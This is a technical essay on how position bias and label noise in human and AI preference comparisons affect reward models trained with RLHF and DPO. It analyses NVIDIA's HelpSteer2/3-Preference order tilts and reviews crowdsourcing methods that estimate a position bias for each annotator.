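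Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, tested how corrupted labels affect the trained language model. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. DPO uses the change in the model's probability of giving a response as the reward, so it scores each response separately and, like a scalar reward model, can't take the order of a pair into account. They treated a large reward model's preferences as the correct labels and corrupted them at rates from 5% to 50%. They then measured how often the trained model's summaries or chat replies beat those of the model before training.

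Below a noise rate of 30%, adding 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, it lowered the win rate by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45% noise but did harm at 50%. Gao and colleagues report that 20% to 40% of the labels used in practice are noisy, so a position bias that adds a few points of error can do little harm or a lot, depending on how noisy the dataset already is.

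On pairs where an unbiased judge errs 25% of the time, the shift judge with $b = 1$ errs 29% of the time with randomized order, and the lapse judge with the same 73% tilt errs 37% of the time. On Gao and colleagues' curve, an error rate of 29% is in the flat part and 37% is close to the steep part.

### Close pairs and clear pairs

Random flips affect every pair at the same rate, but a shift bias mostly affects close pairs, so a uniform flip rate can overstate the bias's harm. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives the observed win rate as $(1-\varepsilon)p + \varepsilon(1-p)$, where $p$ is the true win rate and $\varepsilon$ may differ from pair to pair. Solving for $\varepsilon$ converts any randomized position bias into an equivalent flip rate.

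For $b = 1$, the equivalent rate is 11% at a tie, 9% at a gap of 1, 5% at a gap of 2 and 2% at a gap of 3. For $b = 2$, the rates at the same gaps are 29%, 26%, 18% and 10%. For the judge who picks the first of two equal responses 60% of the time, the equivalent rate is only 2% at a tie under the shift model, compared with 10% on every pair under the lapse model. An experiment that flips 10% of labels uniformly therefore roughly matches the lapse judge but overstates the harm of a modest shift.

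Sun and colleagues used label noise closer to the shift pattern. Their annotator was an existing reward model that chose the better response with probability $\sigma(kD)$, with the sharpness $k$ set to six levels between 10 and 0.5. This made 5% to 38% of the 40,000 labels wrong, mostly on close pairs. For near ties, lowering $k$ from 1 to 0.5 has the same effect as a shift of about 1.8, which corresponds to a judge who picks the first of two equal responses 85% of the time. As the errors increased, Bradley-Terry reward models picked worse answers in best-of-500 sampling.

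Sun and colleagues also trained classifiers that learn whether a response won, without modeling the pair. The classifiers degraded less as label errors increased, but the Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The effect of noise therefore depends partly on the training loss, which the effective sample size doesn't account for. Even this experiment exaggerates the effect of a shift bias on clear pairs, because lowering $k$ shrinks large gaps by the same proportion as small ones.

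The evidence is mixed on whether errors on close pairs do more damage than errors elsewhere. Gao and colleagues compared random flips with noise concentrated on close pairs and found no significant difference at equal overall rates. Wu found a large difference. Reversing the labels of the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward margins nearly destroyed what both reward models learned, while reversing the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. Wu takes this as a warning about annotators, whose preferences are least stable on close calls.

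The warning is too strong for randomized position bias. Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, which is a flip rate of 100%. If a fair coin decides the order and the bias depends on the slot, not on which response fills it, the better response still wins more than half of its votes, so the equivalent flip rate never exceeds 50% for any kind of pair. Position bias can remove nearly all the information from labels on close pairs, but it can't teach the model the opposite of what the judges prefer.

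If the noise only made those labels uninformative, real data suggest that the loss might be small. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF and sorted its pairs by the average margin by which the models scored the chosen response above the rejected one. They then trained a new reward model on each tenth of the data. Models trained on pairs between the 20th and 40th percentiles, where the margin was near zero, had about 50% accuracy, which is chance level. Models trained on the bottom 20%, where the margin was negative, did worse than chance.

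This sorting is partly circular, because the ten models had learned from the same labels. A margin near zero picks out pairs whose labels the models could not reconcile with the rest, and those pairs need not be equal in quality. Some close pairs are also probably valuable. A vote between two almost identical responses adds little information, but a near tie between a thorough, rambling response and a brief, clear one helps the model learn how to weigh clarity against thoroughness. A biased judge makes such trade-offs harder to learn. Sun and colleagues' theory also favors comparing responses of similar quality, because their bound on the error of a learned reward gap grows as the win rate approaches 0 or 1.

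The worst results come from label errors that depend on the text. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compares random and length-dependent label flips on HH-RLHF with a 2.8-billion-parameter model. Under DPO, flipping 10% of labels at random lowered accuracy from 63.3% to 62.3%, while the same rate of length-dependent flips lowered it to 51.7%.

Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they computed a flip probability from features of each pair, such as the length of the responses, and reversed every label whose probability exceeded 0.8. On UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI judgments, the accuracy of a one-billion-parameter model trained with DPO fell from 68.2% to 61.8% with 10% of labels flipped and to 51.9% with 40% flipped. The larger Llama-3.1-8B reached 65.0% with 40% flipped. These experiments also reverse whole groups of pairs, so they overstate the harm that a bias unrelated to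 the text could cause. They better represent annotators who treat long responses differently depending on whether they appear first or second.

Accuracy alone can understate or overstate how much flipped labels harm the trained model. On UltraFeedback, flipping 40% of the labels brought the small model's accuracy close to chance, but its win rate against its starting point fell only from 67.0% to 64.4%. On a second dataset, whose chosen and rejected answers come from clearly different sources, flipping 10% lowered the accuracy only from 98.9% to 93.5% but cut the win rate from 87.0% to 34.1%.

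Xu and colleagues' own method estimates each pair's flip probability during training and builds it into the loss. At 40% flips on UltraFeedback, it kept the small model at 70.8%. The test favored the method, since the researchers gave the estimator features that had also helped to decide the flips. But a developer who records the response order has a similar advantage with position bias, and doesn't have to guess which labels the favored slot helped.

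### When more data makes up the loss

To offset the lost information, a developer must multiply the number of comparisons by the inverse of the usable share. When the order is unrecorded, near-ties require 1.6 times as many comparisons for $b = 1$, 5.7 times as many for $b = 2$, and 3.5 times as many for the lapse judge with $\lambda = 0.46$. These multiples are close to an upper limit for a shift judge, because clear pairs lose less information, but a lapse judge needs a larger multiple to measure large gaps.

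The extra comparisons can be votes on new pairs instead of repeat votes on the same ones. Because a reward model generalizes across pairs, a vote on a new pair usually helps about as much as a second vote on an old one, and new pairs also cover more kinds of text. One label per pair is then enough if the errors are unrelated to the text and the differences that matter recur across the dataset.

However, adding labels can stop helping before it makes up for the harm done by the noise. Shen and colleagues found that enlarging the training set often didn't improve performance on RewardBench and sometimes reduced it. They also found that 10,000 examples from the safety dataset gave better results than 140,000 from HH-RLHF. Where more labels of the same kind no longer help, the noise may do little harm, but a developer can't undo that harm by collecting more of them. When Sun and colleagues increased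 the number of labels from 5,000 to 40,000, their classifiers improved more consistently than the Bradley-Terry models.

Discarding comparisons can work better than adding them. Gao and colleagues kept only pairs on which the better response should win at least 80% of the time, which means a reward gap of about 1.4 or more. This removed over half the data but improved the trained model at every noise rate when the noise fell mainly on close pairs. A stricter threshold of 99% left too little data and made the trained model worse. The 80% filter didn't help against random flips, because it doesn't separate flipped labels from sound ones, so it should help against a shift bias but not against lapses. It would work less well in practice, because the researchers took the confidence from the same reward model that defined which response was better.

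Collecting one label per pair fails when the deciding difference appears in almost no other pair, such as whether an answer gives the right date for an obscure treaty. No other comparison can correct a wrong label there, and a flexible network may memorize it. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes this tendency and warns that reinforcement learning then amplifies the errors.

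The problem is also hard to notice when each pair has only one label. Wu notes that the 0.9-point drop when 10% of labels are flipped is unlikely to prompt a quality check, although a statistical comparison of several retrained models against clean ones detects it easily. Few developers have clean models to compare against. Developers can measure the bias directly by running a swap test on a sample of pairs, without judging every pair twice.

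When the label on an individual pair matters, repeat votes help only if the order is randomized separately for each vote. Suppose the true gap is 1 and the judges have a position bias of $b = 2$. An unbiased judge's single vote is right 73% of the time, while a biased judge's single vote, with randomized order, is right 61% of the time. The majority of seven biased votes, each with its own random order, is right 73% of the time, the same as one unbiased vote. If the developer randomizes the order once and shows it to all seven judges, the majority is right only 54% of the time, which is worse than a single biased vote.

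## HelpSteer2-Preference: a small tilt among slight preferences

The losses calculated so far depend on how biased the judges are, and the examples assumed a figure for that bias. HelpSteer2-Preference, a dataset NVIDIA released in October 2024, provides a measured one. Several annotators judged each pair under detailed guidelines, yet they chose the response labeled "Response 2" somewhat more often than "Response 1".

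### How annotators compared the responses

The pairs come from an earlier NVIDIA dataset, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), which took most of its prompts from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. Each prompt has two responses from different sources, which varied in strength. NVIDIA's newest models at the time wrote 26.9% of the responses, and its two older generations wrote 59.3%. The rest came from Mixtral, another company's open model, and from human writers.

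Annotators rated the two responses one after the other on helpfulness and four other qualities. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues also had them say which response was slightly better, better or much better, which gives a score from −3 (Response 1 much better) to 3 (Response 2 much better). Annotators could reject both responses as invalid, but they couldn't call a tie, because Wang and colleagues wanted them to make a choice and look harder at small differences. The guidelines reserve "slightly better" for pairs that are equally correct and follow the instructions equally well. If the responses are tied in every other way, annotators should pick the shorter one.

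The vendor, Scale AI, gave each pair to three to five annotators. Wang and colleagues kept the three scores closest to one another, averaged them and rounded the result to a whole number. They dropped the 10% of pairs whose three scores still spanned more than two points. Of the roughly 9,100 pairs left, 22% averaged to zero, and they dropped those from training too, as likely noise, which left 7,118 pairs.

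Under these rules, all the retained annotators preferred the same response in every pair that survived. The scale has no zero, so three scores that fall on both sides of zero and span at most two points must be a mix of 1 and −1, and the average of such a mix always rounds to zero.

### Where the tilt lies

The table shows how often each response was preferred, as a share of all 9,100 pairs, including those that averaged to zero. The row for stronger preferences is the difference between the other two rows.

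| Strength of preference | Response 2 ahead | Response 1 ahead | Difference | Response 2's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | 18.5% | 14.8% | 3.7 points | 55.6% |
| Stronger | 23.1% | 21.7% | 1.4 points | 51.6% |
| All | 41.6% | 36.5% | 5.1 points | 53.3% |

Slight preferences make up less than half of the decided pairs but account for 3.7 of the 5.1 points. With about 3,000 slight pairs, the standard error of Response 2's share is about 0.9 points, so a share of 55.6% is far outside what chance would produce. Among stronger preferences, Response 2's excess is about two standard errors, which is borderline.

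### Better answers or biased annotators

Wang and colleagues suggest two possible causes. Stronger models may have written Response 2 more often than Response 1, in which case annotators were right to prefer it. Or annotators may have favored the response they saw later because it left a stronger impression. They consider the effect too small to reduce the usefulness of the data much, and contrast it with the position biases of 25% to 75% that they cite for AI judges.

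The helpfulness ratings also favor Response 2, which got the higher rating in 39.3% of pairs, compared with 33.9% for Response 1. The same people gave both judgments in the same sitting, and the two correlate at 0.90, so the ratings are not independent evidence that Response 2 was better. Annotators also rated the responses in sequence, so a habit of favoring the later one would raise its rating as well. The ratings do rule out the possibility that the tilt comes only from people who saw no difference and had to choose one, because annotators could give both responses the same helpfulness score and the tilt still appeared.

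The concentration among slight preferences is better evidence. A stronger model usually wins a larger share of lopsided comparisons than of close ones, so if the tilt came from placing the stronger model second more often, it should be larger among strong preferences. Suppose the stronger model sat second in 58% of pairs, and won 60% of the slight preferences and 77% of the strong ones. Response 2 would then win 51.6% of the slight preferences and 54.3% of the strong ones. The overall tilt would match the real one, but the table shows a larger tilt among slight preferences. A habit of settling close calls in favor of the later response fits the table better.

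This makes annotator bias more likely to be the main cause but doesn't prove it. If a source that wrote short answers happened to appear second more often, the rule to prefer the shorter of two tied responses would tilt the slight preferences without any position bias. A swap test on a sample of the slight pairs would distinguish these possibilities.

### Whether NVIDIA randomized the order

In describing how they generated the responses and how annotators rated them, Wang and colleagues give no rule for which response came first. The later paper's account of the comparisons doesn't give one either. But the suggestion that stronger models disproportionately wrote Response 2 hints that the order wasn't randomized. If a coin had set the order for each of 9,100 pairs, the stronger source would almost certainly have landed second in between 49% and 51% of them, and placement could explain the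 whole tilt only if the share were nearer 58%. Researchers who knew the order was random would have had no reason to propose uneven placement, so they probably hadn't randomized it, or couldn't confirm that the vendor had.

All the annotators of a pair probably saw the responses in the same order. They scored "Response 1" against "Response 2" and used those labels in their written reasons. Wang and colleagues describe how they cleaned up these reasons for release, but mention no step that switches the labels back for annotators who saw the reverse order. Their recency explanation also works only if annotators saw the dataset's Response 2 second.

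Annotators who see two responses in the same order are biased toward the same one, so averaging their preferences doesn't cancel the bias. If three annotators each pick the later of two equally good responses 55.6% of the time, the majority picks it 58% of the time.

NVIDIA's filter would further amplify a lean toward the later response that annotators share. If the three annotators give only scores of 1 and −1, a pair survives only when they are unanimous, so the odds that a surviving label favors the later response are each annotator's odds cubed. Individual odds of 1.25 to 1 become 1.95 to 1, so the later response would win 66% of the surviving ties. Conversely, if all the slight-preference pairs were true ties, the 55.6% in the released labels could come from annotators who each picked the later response only 52% of the time.

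High agreement is therefore weaker evidence of good labels than it appears. Wang and colleagues report that filtering raised Cohen's kappa from 0.489 to 0.878, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. But kappa also counts agreement that arises because annotators saw the responses in the same order.

If NVIDIA also placed some sources second more often than others, a scalar reward model would learn only a small false preference for their style. A source placed second 58% of the time would win 50.9% of the slight preferences against an equally good rival, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.04.

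### What the tilt costs

Suppose the tilt is entirely position bias and the order was set by coin flip. Under the shift model, with no record of the order, the effective sample size is 99.1% of the actual size at the overall tilt and 97.5% at the tilt among slight preferences. The overall loss is equivalent to about 60 of the 7,118 pairs. The released data keep the labels Response 1 and Response 2, so a developer could fit the bias and roughly halve the loss.

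These figures are closer to a floor than to an estimate, for several reasons:

- The shift model is the cheap case. Under the lapse model, the same tilt implies lapse rates of 6.5% overall and 11% among slight preferences, and the losses rise to 13% and 21%.
- Opposite habits cancel in a pooled figure. If half the annotators pick the later of two equal responses 75% of the time and the other half 36% of the time, the average is still about 55.5%, but the loss on near ties is about 30%.
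- "Slightly better" includes pairs with a real if modest difference, where position decides less. The bias on true ties could be larger than 55.6%.
- Placement may have hidden part of the bias. If better responses came first more often, annotators' preference for the later slot had to overcome that before any tilt could appear.

If stronger models instead caused the whole tilt, there is no loss from position bias. But there is some sign that position had an effect, because NVIDIA's pairwise reward model scored 88.1 on RewardBench when trained with extra copies of the pairs in swapped order and 86.8 without them. Wang and colleagues credit the difference to reduced position bias, but the copies also double the training data, which may also have helped.

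### Whether near ties are worth getting right

How much the concentration among slight preferences matters depends on how much harm wrong labels on near ties do, which is disputed. One view is that they do little. If two responses differ in quality by 0.1 and the reward model prefers the worse one, the user loses 0.1 in quality. Labels on near ties are also unreliable, so a developer may do better to rely on the clear cases.

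Several of NVIDIA's choices fit this view. Wang and colleagues dropped the pairs that averaged to zero. Their best training loss, Scaled Bradley-Terry, multiplies the usual loss on each pair by the strength of the preference, so a strong preference counts three times as much as a slight one. On RewardBench this loss scored 92.7, against 91.5 for the ordinary one. On the benchmark's hard chat comparisons, which compare a great answer with a good one, it scored 83.5 against 80.3. Giving slight preferences less relative weight didn't make the model worse at fine distinctions. This doesn't show that slight preferences are useless, because the strength scores also add information that the ordinary loss ignores.

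The opposing view starts from how developers use the reward model. Early in training, a language model writes both good and bad answers, and a crude reward model can tell them apart. Later, its answers resemble one another, and nearly every comparison is a near tie. Suppose a developer picks the best of 16 answers with a reward model whose scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the true quality of the answers has a standard deviation of 1, the developer gets about 96% of the improvement that a perfect reward model would give. If that standard deviation falls to 0.3, the developer gets only 71%. The absolute loss also grows, from 0.07 to 0.16, even though each mistake now loses less quality.

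NVIDIA's forced choice follows from this second concern. Among pairs whose responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators still agreed on a preference in 45.5% of cases, so the comparisons captured differences that the ratings missed. A newer test, RM-Bench, measures how well reward models detect subtle differences. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025), the follow-up to the 2024 dataset, explains that the test's chat section inserts errors into good answers, sometimes by changing a single word. On the hard subset, where the wrong answer is also longer or better formatted, the best reward model scored only 56.1% before the new dataset, not far above chance.

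Another result in the same paper could favor the second view. Preferences cluster near zero in the multilingual part of the 2025 dataset, while in the English parts they cluster at clear preferences. The reward model that NVIDIA trained on the multilingual part scored 80.0% on the hard subset, against 71.1% for the model trained on the English parts. But the two parts also differ in language, prompts and annotation vendor, and the paper attributes much of the gap to the English model's stronger tendency to score long answers higher, so the result is weak evidence about slight preferences.

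Which view is right depends on how similar the answers are when the developer uses the reward model. Under either view, the tilt in HelpSteer2-Preference is not a serious problem, because erasing the difference among slight preferences would change only about 170 labels, or 2.4% of the training pairs. Someone who considers slight preferences the most valuable part of the data has more reason to worry about larger biases on close pairs, such as those of some AI judges.

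### People's own inconsistency

People also change their minds, and this affects slight preferences far more than the tilt does. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time, with a rate of 73.9% (34 of 46) where they had first called one response much better and 58.6% (17 of 29) where they had called it slightly better. The researchers then tested their reward models only on the "much better" pairs.

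The samples are small, so the consistency rate for slight preferences could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 74%, and the difference between the two groups could be chance. The scale also had an option for "about the same", so a participant who moved from a slight preference to that option counted as inconsistent without having reversed their preference. If all the repeats had been two-way choices, a consistency rate of 58.6% would mean that a single slight preference matches the person's usual leaning about 71% of the time, which is like flipping 29% of the labels at random. The HelpSteer2 tilt, even if it comes from lapses, amounts to flipping less than 6% of slight labels.

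However, comparing the two figures directly makes position bias look less serious than it is. Annotators change their minds independently of one another, so averaging three of them removes much of that noise. Averaging doesn't remove a bias they share from seeing the responses in the same order.

### Swap tests on human judges

In *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024), people in India compared the answers of 30 language models in ten Indian languages. Three annotators judged each pair and the majority decided, with ties allowed. The researchers repeated a random 10% of the pairs with the two answers switched, and the verdict stayed the same more than 90% of the time on average. They conclude that position bias was very low.

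In their design, each model supplied Response A and Response B equally often, so a lean toward one position couldn't come from stronger models appearing there more often. NVIDIA's data doesn't rule that out. The annotators' choices showed no particular lean toward either option, which is good evidence against a large bias in one direction.

This is weaker evidence about near ties. The models ranged from Llama-2 7B, which ranked near the bottom in every language, to GPT-4o, which ranked near the top, so many pairs were easy to judge and position could hardly change the verdict. A majority of three annotators is also steadier than a single annotator. And a result of just over 90% is compatible with a bias as large as NVIDIA's. If the HelpSteer2 tilt is interpreted as lapses, swapping the responses would change the verdict in about 6.5% of all pairs and 11% of the slight ones. A swap test with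 nearly equal responses, reported separately from the clear cases, would be a much more sensitive check.

### Order data in HelpSteer3

Few developers publish order data for human comparisons, but NVIDIA did so again in HelpSteer3-Preference. The dataset has 40,476 pairs, with responses from 17 models, and uses nearly the same filtering as HelpSteer2-Preference. Wang and colleagues report the average preference on the same scale from −3 to 3, where a positive number favors Response 2.

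| Dataset or part | Pairs | Average preference | Distance from zero in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 9,125 | 0.065 | 3.6 |
| HelpSteer3, all | 40,476 | −0.003 | 0.3 |
| General | 18,638 | 0.030 | 2.0 |
| Science and mathematics | 4,918 | 0.023 | 0.8 |
| Code | 8,857 | −0.128 | 6.3 |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | 0.042 | 2.2 |

The standard errors in the last column are calculated from the published standard deviations. HelpSteer2-Preference calls the position bias low because every average is small compared with the spread of individual scores, and it again lists uneven placement of the models and annotator bias as possible causes.

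The overall average of −0.003 is close to zero because tilts in opposite directions cancel. Code annotators leaned toward Response 1 about twice as far as the HelpSteer2 annotators had leaned toward Response 2, while the other three groups leaned slightly toward Response 2. The vendor alone doesn't explain the difference, since the annotators of code, science and general questions all worked through Scale AI. The code responses were the longest in the dataset, averaging about 2,100 characters, and the code annotators had software engineering experience, but we can't tell from the averages whether either fact matters.

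An average preference also combines how often annotators chose a response with how strongly they preferred it. In HelpSteer2-Preference, slight preferences account for 3.7 of the 5.1 percentage points of difference in wins, but only about 0.037 of the 0.065 average preference, because the average gives stronger preferences two or three times the weight. The average for code tasks could therefore come from many slight preferences or fewer strong ones. To know whether position decides near ties, a developer needs the counts at each strength for each kind of task.

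## Crowdsourced rankings with a bias estimated for each annotator

NVIDIA's published figures are totals over all annotators, so they can't show whether everyone slightly favored one position or a few people strongly favored it. Researchers who use crowdsourcing to rank photographs or documents often record each person's answers, and some have estimated a separate position bias for each annotator. These estimates matter for reward learning because a strongly biased annotator has less influence on the learned ranking, even when the order is random.

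### A position term for each annotator

Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators*, code an answer as +1 if annotator $\alpha$ picks the item on the left and −1 if the annotator picks the one on the right. Their model of the answer, with item $i$ on the left and item $j$ on the right, is

$$Y_{ij}^{\alpha} = \theta_i - \theta_j + \gamma^{\alpha} + \varepsilon_{ij}^{\alpha}$$

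where $\theta_i$ and $\theta_j$ are the scores of the items, $\gamma^{\alpha}$ is the annotator's position bias and $\varepsilon$ is noise. A positive $\gamma^{\alpha}$ means a lean toward the left. The bias adds to the answer itself, whereas in the shift model it adds to the log-odds, so this linear model can't represent a bias that fades as the gap between the items grows.

Xu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of biased annotator. "The bad", some of whom may be bots, always click the same side without looking, so their lapse rate is 1. "The ugly" click one side when they are tired or a pair confuses them, and answer normally when the difference is clear. The shift model roughly fits this second group if confusion causes the bias, but tired annotators may also click one side on easy pairs.

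The researchers assume that the bias $\gamma^{\alpha}$ is zero for most annotators and look for the exceptions. If they fitted a bias for everyone, chance would make almost every estimate nonzero. They start with a penalty heavy enough to make every bias zero, relax it step by step, and record when each annotator's bias becomes nonzero.

To judge which entries are real, the researchers give every annotator a decoy, an artificial term with the same correlations as the real one but no connection to anyone's answers. If the decoy enters first, the annotator shows no more bias than chance would produce. The researchers also use the number of decoys that enter first to estimate how many false alarms there are among the annotators whose real terms enter first, and they set the cutoff so that false alarms should make up about 10% of the annotators they flag. They then refit the scores with a position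 term for each flagged annotator and none for the others.

They tested this on 150 simulated annotators, 50 of whom let position decide 10% to 40% of their answers. On average, the method found 48 to 50 of these 50, and false alarms made up 9.5% to 12.6% of the flags. That detection rate is surprisingly high for annotators near the 10% end. The simulation used 16 items, so even an annotator who judged all 120 possible pairs and let position decide 10% of them would click the favored side only about 12 more times than the other, which is roughly the difference chance alone produces. The description of the simulation doesn't explain how the method could detect these annotators so reliably.

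The proof behind the 10% figure also assumes that answers are normally distributed. A reviewer for ICML, the conference that published the paper, pointed out that the real answers take only two values. The flags are therefore a good screening tool, but their error rate is not guaranteed.

### Thirty photographs

In the clearest of the four real datasets, volunteers on a Chinese crowdsourcing platform looked at two photographs at a time and picked the older person. The dataset contains 14,011 comparisons of 30 photographs by 94 annotators, and the researchers knew the true ages.

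The method flagged 17 annotators, who gave 1,645 judgments, or about 12% of the total. One clicked left all 63 times, and another clicked right all 30 times. The most active clicked left 90 times and right 270 times. If that imbalance came from lapses that always went to the right, the lapse rate was about 50%. Only three of the 17 clicked the same side every time, and they gave 133 judgments between them, so nearly all of the flagged judgments came from people who sometimes answered properly.

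A few of the flags for position bias are doubtful. For example, one flagged annotator clicked left 32 times and right 48 times, but an unbiased person would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in 11. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the "ugly" annotators may be good ones.

Adding the position terms changed the ranks of 13 of the 30 photographs, none by more than two places. By the printed ranks, the correction reversed ten of the 435 pairs, all between photographs with close scores. Xu and colleagues also list the true order of the photographs, which shows that nine of these reversals were correct and one was incorrect. However, the corrected scores of two photographs don't match their printed ranks. If the scores are right, seven reversals were correct, one was incorrect, and three others can't be checked because the paper gives no true order for those pairs.

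So the biased 12% of the judgments had disturbed about 2% of the ranking. The correction couldn't have done much more, because in a linear fit an annotator's position term affects a photograph's score only if that annotator saw the photograph on one side more often than on the other. With perfectly balanced placement, the corrected scores would equal the original ones. The term corrects for chance imbalances in placement but doesn't restore the gaps between scores that the bias shrinks.

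The method's final equation also keeps the biased answers, although later researchers have described it as discarding every label from biased annotators, and Xu and colleagues write of removing them. When the fit subtracts a bias of about 1 from 63 answers that all equal +1, each answer becomes about zero, which counts as a tie between two photographs. These ties pull the scores together.

### A button that was already selected

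Xu and colleagues applied the method to three more datasets. In one, 342 people compared the quality of distorted versions of the same image, giving 52,043 comparisons over 15 original images. For the first original, the method flagged 20 people, all biased toward the left. Thirteen of them had answered left every time, one 90 times. The researchers checked the platform and found that it had preselected the left button, so a lazy annotator could submit an answer without making a choice. A developer can prevent this bias by leaving both buttons blank.

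In one of the other two datasets, people judged which of two texts was harder to read, and in the other, which of two universities was more attractive to attend. The table summarizes the flagged annotators in the three datasets for which the paper lists every one. The percentages come from adding up Xu and colleagues' click counts.

| Dataset | Annotators | Comparisons | Flagged | Share of comparisons from flagged annotators | Their clicks on their own favored side | Their clicks on the left, pooled |
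|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages | 94 | 14,011 | 17 | 12% | 84% | 67% |
| Reading level | 346 | 8,000 | 6 | 1% | 81% | 55% |
| Universities | 340 | 8,823 | 36 | 23% | 78% | 60% |

The last two columns differ because some people favored the left and others the right. In the reading data, the six flagged annotators together clicked left 63 times and right 52 times, which looks nearly even, although each of them leaned heavily one way. The 81% somewhat overstates their true bias, since the method flagged them because their counts were lopsided.

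Flags on individual annotators are unreliable when the samples are small. The method flagged one person in the university data after a single click and another after two. Xu and colleagues argue that a simple cutoff on the ratio of left to right clicks would do worse. They cite two annotators in the reading data who each clicked left six times out of six. The method flagged only the one whose answers matched the overall ranking three times out of six. The other's answers matched it five times, so the left item had usually been the correct answer.

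This is sensible when there is a right answer, but it means the method judges position bias partly by disagreement with the majority. In matters of taste, a person with unusual preferences whose favorites happened to appear on the left looks more biased than someone with conventional preferences who made the same clicks.

### A lapse rate for each worker

Researchers at the search company Yandex took a different approach. Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, propose a model called factorBT, in which worker $k$ prefers item $i$ to item $j$ with probability

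$$\sigma(\gamma_k)\,\sigma(s_i - s_j) + \big(1 - \sigma(\gamma_k)\big)\,\sigma(x_{kij} \cdot r_k)$$

The scores $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the items' rewards. Worker $k$ judges by content in a share $\sigma(\gamma_k)$ of comparisons, so $1 - \sigma(\gamma_k)$ is that worker's lapse rate. The vector $x_{kij}$ describes features of the task that shouldn't matter, such as which item is on the left, and $r_k$ is the worker's reaction to them. If position is the only feature, with $x = 1$ when $i$ is on the left and $x = -1$ when it is on the right, a worker who lapses almost always picks the left item when $r_k$ is large and positive, and the right item when it is large and negative. This is the lapse model with a separate lapse rate and direction for each worker.

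In a simulation with 100 items and 100 workers, the estimated item scores correlated with the true scores at 0.92, and the estimates of how often workers judged by content correlated with the true rates at 0.81. Bugakova and colleagues also report a ranking accuracy of 0.51 for this simulation, which is close to chance and hard to reconcile with the other figures.

Their main competitor is CrowdBT, from *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting* (Chen, Bennett and colleagues, 2013). CrowdBT gives each annotator one number, $\eta_k$, the chance that the annotator reports the true preference on a pair. A perfect annotator has $\eta_k = 1$. An annotator who answers at random has $\eta_k = 0.5$, and those answers don't affect the fitted ranking. An annotator who is almost always wrong has a value near 0, and the model reverses those answers.

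CrowdBT does not model position, but it should handle lapses if the order is randomized separately for each judgment. Lapses at a rate $\lambda$ then act as random label flips at a rate $\lambda/2$, which CrowdBT describes exactly with $\eta_k = 1 - \lambda/2$. An annotator who always clicks left gets $\eta_k = 0.5$ and has no influence.

### Adding workers who always click left

Bugakova and colleagues tested the models on the full version of the reading data, which Chen and colleagues had collected for CrowdBT. The dataset has 490 texts, some with expert ratings of difficulty from 1 to 12. It also has 13,856 judgments from 624 workers on 1,424 pairs of texts, or about ten workers per pair. No worker gave more than 40 judgments. Bugakova and colleagues measured accuracy as the share of text pairs that the fitted scores put in the same order as the expert ratings.

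Chen and colleagues had already found that rating the annotators helps a little here. On 12,728 of the comparisons, CrowdBT reached 69.8%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary Bradley-Terry model at the same setting. The gain is small partly because the annotators were good; CrowdBT rated about half of them as perfect.

Bugakova and colleagues added simulated workers who always chose the first passage. Each did 22 tasks, the average for a real worker. The researchers increased the number of simulated workers in steps from zero to the number of real workers, at which point half of all judgments did not depend on the texts. Only factorBT stayed stable as this number grew. It was also the most accurate method before the researchers added any simulated workers, which they take as a sign that the original data contained position bias.

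The test suits factorBT, because the added workers follow its lapse model with a lapse rate of 100%. CrowdBT should give such workers a quality of 0.5, so it is odd that it did poorly. One likely reason is that each pair had a fixed passage A and passage B. If every worker saw a given pair in the same order, the added workers all voted for the same passage and agreed with one another more consistently than the real workers did. A model that rates people by how well their answers fit a common ranking can then rate the added workers as reliable. If the order had been randomized for each judgment, their votes would have contradicted each other.

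The researchers also used two private datasets that compare pages of search results, with about 20 workers per query. In the first, workers chose between the first page of Google's results and the fifth page of Yandex's, so the better page was clear. However, the workers came through a Yandex service, and some could recognize Yandex's design. Only factorBT's estimate stayed steady as left-clicking workers were added to the data. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model, which treats all workers equally, distorted the gap between the pages but kept Google ahead throughout, as the general argument for randomization would predict. Apart from factorBT, every model that tried to correct for worker quality or position put the worse page ahead at some point.

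The second dataset gave a mixed result. It compared Yandex's results for a query with Google's results for an altered version of the query, such as "Tom" instead of "Tom and Jerry", so Yandex should win. Bugakova and colleagues added equal numbers of workers who always clicked left and workers who always picked Yandex. Only FactorBT and CrowdBT picked the right winner, and CrowdBT looked steadier, although it represents neither bias. The researchers say this needs more study.

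A possible explanation is that half of the added workers were right by accident, since always picking Yandex means always picking the better page in this dataset. CrowdBT can reasonably rate those workers as excellent, while factorBT may attribute the same answers to bias and give them less weight. The failure of the ordinary model is harder to explain. With random order, the added workers would have favored Yandex by three votes to one and pushed the total in the right direction, so either the original workers preferred the worse page or the left and right positions weren't balanced.

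### Whether anyone randomized the order

None of these datasets comes with a clear statement that chance decided which item appeared on the left.

- **Ages and image quality.** Xu and colleagues assume random placement when they set up their model, but don't report it for either dataset.
- **Reading level.** Chen and colleagues drew the pairs at random, and don't mention which passage came first or whether the order changed between workers.
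- **Universities.** The platform showed people random pairs of universities, which again leaves the sides open.
- **Search results.** Bugakova and colleagues don't describe how they placed the two pages.

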